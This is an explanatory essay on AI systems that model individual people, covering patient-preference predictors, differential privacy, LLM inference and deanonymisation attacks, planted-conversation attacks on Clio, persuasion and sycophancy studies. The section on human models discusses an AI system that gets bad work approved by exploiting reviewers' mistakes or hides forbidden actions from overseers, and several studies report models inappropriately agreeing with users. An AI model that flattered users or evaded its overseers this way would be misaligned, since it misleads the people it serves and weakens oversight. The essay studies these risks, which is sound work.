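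Some patients have no family to consult. Kenny Choo, who led a study of an AI system for planning end-of-life care, says in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* that for a growing number of people, the alternative to AI is a stranger or nobody. For these patients, even a predictor no more accurate than a typical relative could be an improvement.

### Answering dilemmas in advance

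Another approach is to collect better evidence while people can still provide it. In dilemma training, a person makes difficult hypothetical choices, and a system learns from them to predict the person's other choices. An August 2026 study tried this with 12 pairs of people. The system predicted 81.7% of choices correctly, while relatives predicted 55.0%.

That is a large gap, but the sample was only 12 pairs. If the system's lead varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the average lead of 26.7 points would be about 16 points. The relatives' score was also 13 points below the usual 68%, so these dilemmas may have been unusually hard for relatives, or these relatives may have been unusually poor at guessing. The result justifies a larger study, but it isn't enough to assume that hospitals would see the same advantage.

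Simulations suggest that a model may need only a few of a person's answers to predict their treatment choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng), GPT-4's accuracy for simulated patients rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. In a later test, reported in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues), accuracy was 75.5% with one earlier choice and 78.2% with three. Real patients may be less consistent than simulated ones, and more likely to be influenced by something the questions didn't cover.

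Marchegiani thinks the "unnecessary" half of her dilemma applies especially well to answers collected in advance, because doctors could read the answers themselves and the patient could have spent the time writing a directive. This is convincing if the patient answered a question about the exact situation that has arisen, but usually there will be some difference. S might have said she would accept six months on a breathing machine for a 40% chance of speaking again, but not for a 10% chance. If her actual chance was 20%, her doctors would not know from either answer what to do. A model could estimate her choice from her other answers and from those of people who had made similar trade-offs.

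Dilemma training therefore avoids the dilemma when a patient's answers are informative but don't settle the case. It also partly answers Annoni's objection, because people know what their answers are for and could formally authorise that use. But it doesn't help patients like S and Alice, who left no instructions. People who never get round to writing a directive may not answer dilemmas either, unless they find that easier or more interesting.

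A predictor could also draft an advance directive for someone to correct and sign while they still can. The prediction would then become the person's own decision, unless the system had swayed them. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2025) explored this risk with the system that Choo's team built in Singapore. Fifteen people told it what mattered to them and worked through five scenarios, including a treatable infection, a terminal illness and a family conflict. They agreed with its recommendations 86.7% of the time. NUS Medicine's page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, which describes a predictor that learns from similar exercises, gives this figure as an early result.

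Choo warns against treating the 86.7% as a measure of success, because people may simply have gone along with the system. In about 12% of cases, they first disagreed with its recommendation and then accepted it. If the 86.7% includes those cases, the system matched people's first choices only about three-quarters of the time. Those who changed their minds may have come to understand their own values better, or they may have adopted someone else's. Participants had to record their own choice before seeing each recommendation. Predictors that draft directives should require this too, so that doctors can later see what the patient thought before seeing the recommendation.

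## What each method reveals about a person

A predictor trained on a patient's emails and medical records exposes much of their private life, whereas Shalowitz and colleagues' rule needed only opinion surveys. Those surveys still required people to give answers, but an estimate for a whole population can be accurate even when no single answer can be trusted, so it is possible to learn about the group while hiding what each person said.

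### Hiding answers with noise

Randomised response is a survey technique from the 1960s that does this. Suppose a survey asks 10,000 people whether they have ever had an eating disorder. Each person privately uses a random device, such as a spinner, which tells them to answer truthfully with probability 3/4 and otherwise to give the opposite answer. If the true share is p, the expected share of people who say yes is

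0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

If 40% say yes, p is about 30%. Chance typically shifts the share who say yes by half a percentage point, which shifts the estimate of p by one point.

Of every 100 people, 30 have had an eating disorder. On average, 22.5 of those 30 say yes, as do 17.5 of the other 70. The probability that someone who said yes has had an eating disorder is therefore 22.5/40, or about 56%. For someone who said no, it is still 12.5%.

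A yes is three times as likely from someone for whom it is true (0.75) as from someone for whom it is false (0.25), so each answer can multiply or divide the odds by three at most. Differential privacy turns this limit into a general definition. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data never changes the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε:

P(result) ≤ e^ε × P(result if one person's data were different)

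In the survey, e^ε = 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller ε means more privacy, and at ε = 0 the result doesn't depend on anyone's data.

This protection makes the estimate less accurate. With honest answers, the typical error would have been just under half a point. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) applies randomised response to the comparisons that train chatbots. If raters report their true choice with probability α, n comparisons are about as informative as (2α − 1)²n honest ones. At α = 3/4 that is a quarter as many, a loss that a developer with a million comparisons could accept.

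If people trust the organisation running the survey with their true answers, it can add noise once, to the total. At the same ε, that noise would typically change the count of people who have had an eating disorder by about 1.3, compared with 87 for randomised response. But the organisation would then hold 10,000 true answers that it could leak or misuse.

Facts about one person are different because other people's errors can't cancel the errors in that person's answers. If two answers are equally likely beforehand, a single response with ε = ln 3 lets an observer guess the true one 75% of the time at best. Asking the same person nine times, with a new spin each time, would raise this to about 95%, but the most the odds could change would rise from a factor of 3 to a factor of 3⁹, or 19,683. An individual model is useful because its output changes with the person's data, and differential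 privacy limits that change.

| Method | What it needs from one person | Would it work if noise hid each person's data? |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A long record of their actions | No |
| Assistance games | Their answers and corrections | No |
| Social media feeds | What they click on, watch and reply to | Only the part learned from other users |
| Shared reward models | Some comparisons, with no name attached | Yes, with more comparisons |
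| Personal reward models | Comparisons linked to that person | Only the shared features |
| Public votes | Their votes | Yes, with enough voters |
| Simulated respondents | Nothing new, only what people have already written | Usually too late, because the text is already public |
| Digital twins | An interview or hundreds of answers | No |
| Predictors of patients' choices | A few background facts, or years of private records | Only the part based on surveys |

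### When totals give people away

Published averages can still reveal an individual's score. If ten colleagues average 60 on a wellbeing questionnaire, and the average falls to 58 when an eleventh joins, the newcomer must have scored 11 × 58 − 10 × 60 = 38.

Leaving out small groups doesn't always protect privacy either. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the report omits the last category, readers can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. A statistic can also expose everyone in a small group at once, such as a recognisable local congregation. The minimum safe group size depends on the subject. Narrowing a finding to twenty identifiable people matters much less if they like swimming than if they asked for advice on ending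 a relationship.

Differentially private noise protects against the subtraction in the first example, but it doesn't stop anyone from applying findings about a population to a person who never took part. Suppose a survey found that most teenagers who ask a certain combination of questions about food have had an eating disorder. If Aisha asks those questions, a chatbot could guess that she has had one, even if she has never mentioned it. Differential privacy guarantees only that the survey would have reached much the same result without any one participant.

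### Guessing from ordinary text

Language models make such guesses easy. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as their age, income and location. GPT-4 correctly inferred that one person lived in Melbourne from their complaint about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. The best model was about 85% accurate, at a hundredth of the cost of human readers. The researchers decided the correct answers themselves by reading the profiles, so the 85% partly measures agreement with careful human guesses. Many of the inferences still succeeded after commercial tools had removed personal details from the text.

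Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had better evidence about who people were, because participants reported their own age, gender and country. The researchers collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed every message that a language model had flagged as an explicit self-description, and asked the same model to infer the three facts from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. For most people whose country or gender the model identified reliably, the first 5% of their messages was enough. Some clues were hard to remove, such as the use of Portuguese, which points to Brazil.

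The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to guess that people who asked technical questions were men and that people who wrote fluent English were American. It recognised only half of the women as women and about half of the Pakistani users as Pakistani, and it put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. Like partial pooling when there is little data about a person, the model did worst on people who differed from the typical user its guesses assumed. These people kept more of their privacy, but a system that relied on the model's guesses would adapt to traits they didn't have.

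A few inferred facts can be enough to identify a person. There are about 58,400 combinations of sex and date of birth among people under 80. In an area with 10,000 people spread evenly over those combinations, the chance that nobody else shares your combination is about 84%. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known estimate that zip code, birth date and gender uniquely identify 87% of Americans.

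Lermen and colleagues tested whether a language model with web search could identify people from their posts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. The model correctly named 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so someone could try thousands of accounts. People who publish their real names are probably easier to identify than those who try to hide, so the success rate is likely to be lower for most anonymous accounts.

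### Analysing chats in aggregate

Companies can learn what their users want without staff reading their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for this. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few users. A model then describes each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that contain private information. On nearly 20,000 invented conversations, the system put 94% in the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

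These safeguards depend on language models following instructions, so they offer no mathematical guarantee. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of the system by planting conversations in the data. They recovered the illness from up to 65% of the invented medical chats they targeted, though the attack worked less often on larger collections. Anthropic considers planting conversations impractical, partly because an attacker wouldn't know when a study was sampling. It also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London try for two weeks to identify users from published results, and they identified nobody. That is reassuring, but it didn't test planted conversations.

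Privacy also makes mistakes harder to find. When outside researchers used the system in 2026, they couldn't read any of the roughly 250,000 conversations in each study. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories without anyone noticing. Anthropic withheld one set of results because it suspected this had happened.

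Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a similar system with differential privacy and measured how much the guarantee worsened the results. The table shows the share of topics from a non-private analysis that the private one also found. The values of ε are totals for the three main steps.

| Setting | ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 91% |
| Weakest privacy | 16 | 72% |
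| Strongest privacy | 4 | 8% |

The number of summaries fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to about 300 at the strongest. An ε of 4 still lets the odds change by a factor of about 55, compared with 3 in the survey on eating disorders. A developer that used the strongest setting to find out what people want would learn about the most common requests but miss most of the others.

The guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time, so someone with many conversations can affect the results many times over, as Razeghi (2026) points out in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*. Razeghi's method limits each person's total contribution before adding noise, so the guarantee can cover all of a person's conversations. It counts only topics the analyst has defined in advance, so it is better suited to tracking known concerns than to discovering new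 ones.

### Personalising without collecting everything

An individual model exposes less if it stays on the person's own device. In federated learning, each device trains a copy of a shared model on its user's data and sends back only the changes, which a server averages. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 40 simulated users in four equal groups that disagreed about how simple and how humorous answers should be.

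The shared reward model predicted 50% of users' choices, no better than guessing, because opposite preferences had cancelled out. After ten more training steps on each user's own data, accuracy rose to 93%. A model trained on everyone's data in one place reached only 52% after the same ten steps. Kim and colleagues think the shared model had learned to recognise what distinguishes two answers, so each device only had to learn which kind its user preferred.

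When some groups were larger than others, the shared model leaned towards the majority and adapted poorly to the rest. The researchers address this by giving each group equal influence during training, but that requires sorting users by their preferences, which reveals something about them. Each simulated user also had more than 1,000 comparisons. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) points out that personal data on a device can be too scarce for this. A device that sees only its own user also can't tell how that user differs from others. The changes a device sends can also leak information about the data behind them, so a firm privacy guarantee still requires adding noise.

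*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) collects comparisons without recording who made them and finds the main ways preferred behaviour differs from rejected behaviour. As with other personal reward models, a new user's comparisons then set the weight of each difference. The researchers tested the method on simulated robots, including one in a kitchen where users wanted different tasks done.

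| Kitchen | Choices predicted, raters known | Choices predicted, raters anonymous | Task success, raters known | Task success, raters anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible tasks | 100% | 90% | 83% | 33% |
| Four possible tasks | 78% | 72% | 66% | 5% |

Anonymity lowered accuracy by only 6 points in the kitchen with four tasks, but the robot then almost never did what the user wanted. As with inverse reinforcement learning, a model that predicts choices fairly well can still lead to poor actions. The method protects the privacy of only the people who supplied the original comparisons, since the new user must still reveal their own preferences to the robot.

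### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A company's guess about a user's income therefore counts, even if it is wrong. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their preferences, health or behaviour. A company that does this needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, and must tell the person it is doing so. People can ask for a copy of their data, have errors corrected and, in many circumstances, have the data deleted. If they object to profiling for direct marketing, the company must stop it.

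Stricter rules apply to information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, which companies often need explicit consent to use. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that these rules also cover data that reveal such facts indirectly, such as a spouse's name, which can reveal someone's sexual orientation. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. These would include deciding on someone's medical treatment, but rarely choosing their next video.

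The GDPR gives people some rights over what systems infer about them, but those rights are hard to use. People seldom know what a system has inferred, and an estimate that someone is 70% likely to be religious isn't clearly an error if they turn out not to be. The right to move data to another company covers what people provided, not what the company inferred from it. Zaman and Garimella, citing the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt, write that the GDPR gives people almost no protection against inferences, but that understates what the law covers.

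The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. According to Anthropic's appendix, draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board set three tests for anonymity. Nobody should be able to single out a person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about that person. Chat histories with the names removed could easily fail the last test. Some of these rules may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including its definition of personal data.

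### Seeing and deleting a chatbot's memories

Chatbots' settings offer some of this control directly. When OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, users could read a list of saved memories and delete them one at a time. ChatGPT could also draw on past conversations without saving a memory. Users could switch this off, but they couldn't see a list of the information it drew from those conversations. Deleting a conversation didn't delete memories already saved from it. Later that year, Anthropic added memory to Claude for paying users, as a written summary they could read and edit.

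Even a complete list of memories wouldn't show what a model could infer from them. If Aisha deleted a saved note about her therapy, a chatbot with access to her old conversations might still work out her history from questions about meal plans. To prevent that, she would have to delete those conversations too, or turn off the chatbot's access to them. The chatbot would then probably answer her question about losing weight as it would anyone else's.

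## Whether AI systems should contain detailed models of people

Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to know less about people for a reason other than privacy. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a very capable system might be safer if it knew little about how people think. By "human models" they mean models of people's preferences, judgement or behaviour, including both individual models and population-level information. They don't consider their arguments decisive, but they want more research on safe systems that don't use such models.

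### The case for knowing less

One argument against detailed models of people is that they could make human review of a system's work less reliable. Suppose a city has an AI system design its public transport, and engineers review the design before anyone builds it. If the system has learned what engineers approve of, it may produce a design that suits their judgement better than it suits passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying past exam papers, which can raise a student's marks without teaching them the subject.

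Suppose half of the system's designs are good, and the engineers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 90% chance of being good. If the system's knowledge of engineers leads them to approve 60% of its bad designs, the chance falls to 60%. But knowing about people should also help the system design better transport. If 80% of its designs were good, an approved one would have an 86% chance of being good, close to the original 90%. So models of people make approval weaker evidence that a design is good, but they don't necessarily make the approved designs worse.

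Human models could also make programming errors more dangerous. If an error reverses a system's goal, a system meant to solve puzzles will just be bad at puzzles, but one meant to satisfy people's preferences may act against those preferences. A system can also more easily hide something its overseers would forbid if it has a model of the mistakes they tend to make. Kumar and Garrabrant write that modelling people is "very close to human manipulation in design space".

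The meaning of "close" here is unclear. One critic imagines a police analyst who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. Such a model is close, in a sense, to one that plans the perfect crime, but nobody would refuse to build it for that reason. Garrabrant later explained that by "close" he meant hard for an overseer to tell apart. An overseer might be able to tell whether a system is reasoning about physics or about people, but would find it much harder to tell whether a system that reasons about people is trying to help or manipulate them. A ban on all reasoning about people might therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

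### Why human models are hard to avoid

Rohin Shah, who led the 2019 study on learning people's biases, agrees that modelling people brings a system closer to manipulating them. But he doubts that leaving out models of people would work, partly because oversight can itself teach a system about people. If overseers judge how a system reached its results as well as the results themselves, they can catch a bad method before it does harm, but the system also learns what people notice and approve of.

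Shah concedes that this kind of oversight could teach a physics system much more about people than it would otherwise learn. It would make little difference to a marketing system, which has to understand people anyway. He thinks a system's task largely determines how much it learns about people, and would rather see developers build AI for physics and engineering than for sales and marketing.

Without feedback on its reasoning, a system would have to develop its own ways of thinking, which might be strange and hard to check. Garrabrant accepts that this is a serious risk too, and isn't sure which is greater. Shah adds that ignorance of people would give less protection as systems became more capable. A system seeking more resources would have a reason to learn about people, and might do so quickly.

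Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that usefulness is another obstacle. Any explicit description of a task leaves out things people care about, and a system needs some knowledge of people to fill the gaps. There are exceptions, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes without modelling what anyone wants. But a system would need to know something about people to give a good answer to Aisha's question about losing weight.

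Kumar and Garrabrant suggested in 2019 that a system trained in a computer-generated world would be less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Today's chatbots already have a great deal of population-level information from their training text, so the practical choice is whether to add models of individuals.

### Whether population-level knowledge would be safer

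Leaving out models of individuals wouldn't answer the argument about checking a system's work, because a system could get a bad design approved by knowing only which mistakes engineers usually make. Population-level knowledge is also enough to influence people's choices, as automatic enrolment in pensions showed. A system that set out to frustrate the preferences most people share would be a disaster even if it couldn't tell one person from another.

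A system without models of individuals would be less able to exploit or flatter a particular person. How much safety this would add depends on how much influence a system gains from personal data, which researchers have begun to measure.

### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models. Most of the models tried to change the person's mind about a political issue. Some had the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Others were also trained on, or guided by, nine facts such as age, gender and party. The table shows how far different changes moved people's opinions on a 100-point scale.

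| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Using personal data | 0.4 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model trained to predict persuasion (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a short message | 2.9–3.6 |

A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.3 points, so personal data increased the effect by about a twentieth. The margin of error was about 0.2 points, and none of the ways of using the data added more than 1 point. The study therefore gives strong evidence that AI can persuade people, but little evidence that it needs personal data to do so. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

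Smaller studies have had mixed results on whether using personal data makes messages more persuasive. The University of Oxford (2024) reported that GPT-4's political messages were no more persuasive when it tailored them to each reader. Argyle et al. (2025) found that customised messages weren't much more persuasive than a single generic one. But according to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion*, the common theme of existing research is that individualised messages get better results.

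Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure and what they compare. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) distinguishes how persuasive people find a message from whether it changes their attitude, since one can happen without the other. In a trial described in EPFL's *AI’s new power of persuasion*, 820 people debated either GPT-4 or another person, and some of these opponents had personal information about them. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4 with such information persuaded people better than human debaters did. That comparison alone doesn't show how much the information helped, because GPT-4 might also have been more persuasive without it.

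Personal data can even make a message less effective. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals in two studies. Appeals tailored to the reader raised more than generic ones in only one study, while appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. A manipulator who often misjudged people might therefore do better to send everyone the same message.

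Most of this research measures opinions, and the results may not carry over to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports on experiments with 14,779 people in which AI increased actions such as signing real petitions and giving money to charity. The researchers found no evidence that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour. We therefore can't infer from a gain of 0.4 points in opinion how much personal data would help a system get someone to donate.

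A chatbot might also gain influence gradually, by coming to seem like a friend. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot. In a final task, it also didn't make them accept more of its impossible suggestions for using a household object.

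People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, by 0.17 standard deviations. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and accepting plausible suggestions isn't necessarily a mistake. After the first conversation, people with either personalised version were less inclined to take its advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The version with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may have made people reluctant.

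Current evidence therefore doesn't support the fear that a few personal facts make AI much more manipulative. We can conclude less from it about the detailed models that worry Kumar and Garrabrant, because nine demographic and political facts and five days of advice are very different from years of private messages and years of dependence. An experiment that tried to exploit participants' worst fears would be more informative but hard to justify.

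### Do user profiles make chatbots flatter people?

A chatbot can mislead someone without trying to persuade them, by agreeing when it shouldn't. Researchers call this sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement alone doesn't prove sycophancy, because users are often right. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each with a claim whose validity they had assessed, and counted how often 14 models agreed inappropriately.

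Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without any profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models, so the choice of model affected the rate much more than the profile did.

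In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected conversations from 38 American students who used a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person was in the wrong. The table shows the estimated changes for three of the models.

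| Model | Sycophantic with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either, so knowing the user doesn't inevitably lead to flattery. A fourth model, Llama 4 Scout, became more sycophantic even after unrelated synthetic conversations. The changes with profiles were much larger, perhaps partly because the profiles came with instructions to personalise.

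But condensing a conversation can itself cause problems. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, created conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief to an assistant. They gave models either the whole conversation or the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer for the one that fit the user's mistaken belief.

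| What GPT-5.2 received | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

The notes tended to record the user's belief but omit the context that corrected it. Suppose Aisha once said that skipping meals was harmless, and the chatbot explained why it wasn't. A note that recorded only her opinion could make the chatbot's later advice worse than if it remembered nothing.

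When the invented user accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42% to 7% on moral questions. When the user had been right, the stored notes led models to correct 72% to 87% of the moral questions they had first got wrong. Memory made the models follow the user, whether or not the user was right. Including the assistant's side of the conversation in the notes, or summarising the whole exchange, substantially reduced the problem. This conflicts with privacy, because a short profile exposes less about a person than a full history but may give a more misleading picture of them.

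Chatbots also learn flattery in training, so one with no models of individual people could still flatter everyone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of people's choices between chatbot answers. People chose the more agreeable answer between 1.5 and 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, though often in cases where agreement was appropriate. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a small model with an AI judge. Instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that emphasised their opposites.

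### When the profile is wrong

Stored profiles also contain errors. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined real ChatGPT memories and found that 16% were not directly grounded in what users had said. It also found that 52% of all the memories contained psychological information, which can be hard to verify. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) checks such claims by giving a model three facts about someone and sorting the model's claims about that person into stated facts, reasonable inferences, stereotypes and inventions. If Aisha had mentioned only that she sees a therapist, "she has talked to someone about her health" would be a reasonable inference, while "she is fragile" would be a stereotype.

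A memory can also be accurate but out of date. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes a user who asks for resources on Indian classical music. The assistant recommends suitable ones but connects them to the user's old interest in texts and rhythms from the Pacific Islands. Since most of the answer is right, the user may not notice that an old profile has shaped it. The benchmark also covers cases where a system applies a memory to the wrong people, such as when one user's preference for quick decisions affects advice about a decision that several people share.

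Deleting old memories doesn't solve this, because a memory's age is a poor guide to whether it still holds. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 such cases, warns that an assistant may wrongly conclude that someone's situation has changed and overrule preferences they still have. Keeping a memory too long and dropping it too soon can do very different amounts of harm. Remembering an old taste in music for too long does little harm, but forgetting Aisha's anorexia too soon could contribute to a relapse.

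Even a correct, current profile can do harm when it is irrelevant to the question. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding user profiles lowered accuracy on tests of mathematics and general knowledge by up to 4.3%. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), users simulated by a language model ended up with less accurate knowledge when they learned facts from a personalised model than from an ordinary one. Real people might notice more of the errors.

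Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a chatbot might leave the profile out when a task calls for factual correction. That would make sense for a mathematics problem, but Aisha's question about losing weight also looks like a request for facts. Filtering by topic could remove the one detail that makes the usual answer dangerous for her. It would be better for the chatbot to check whether anything in the profile changes which answer is safe, without letting the user's opinions change what it presents as true.

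### Could a model of a person have moral status?

Kumar and Garrabrant also mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that some computations may produce beings that can feel pain or pleasure. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be one of them. If so, a system that simulated a patient's illness a thousand times to predict which treatment they would want might cause suffering each time. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime".

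This worry assumes that the right kind of computation is enough to produce experience, which is disputed, and that the model has whatever properties make people matter morally. A statistical predictor need not have them, because it can predict what someone will say without reproducing what happens in their mind. Neither Shalowitz and colleagues' rule nor partial pooling involves anything that could plausibly suffer.

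Digital twins are harder to judge because researchers don't fully understand how language models produce their answers. But if a typical twin had moral status, the most likely reason would be some property of the language model itself, which it would have no matter whom the prompt described. Bostrom's worry applies more directly to simulating a particular person's brain in detail to improve predictions.
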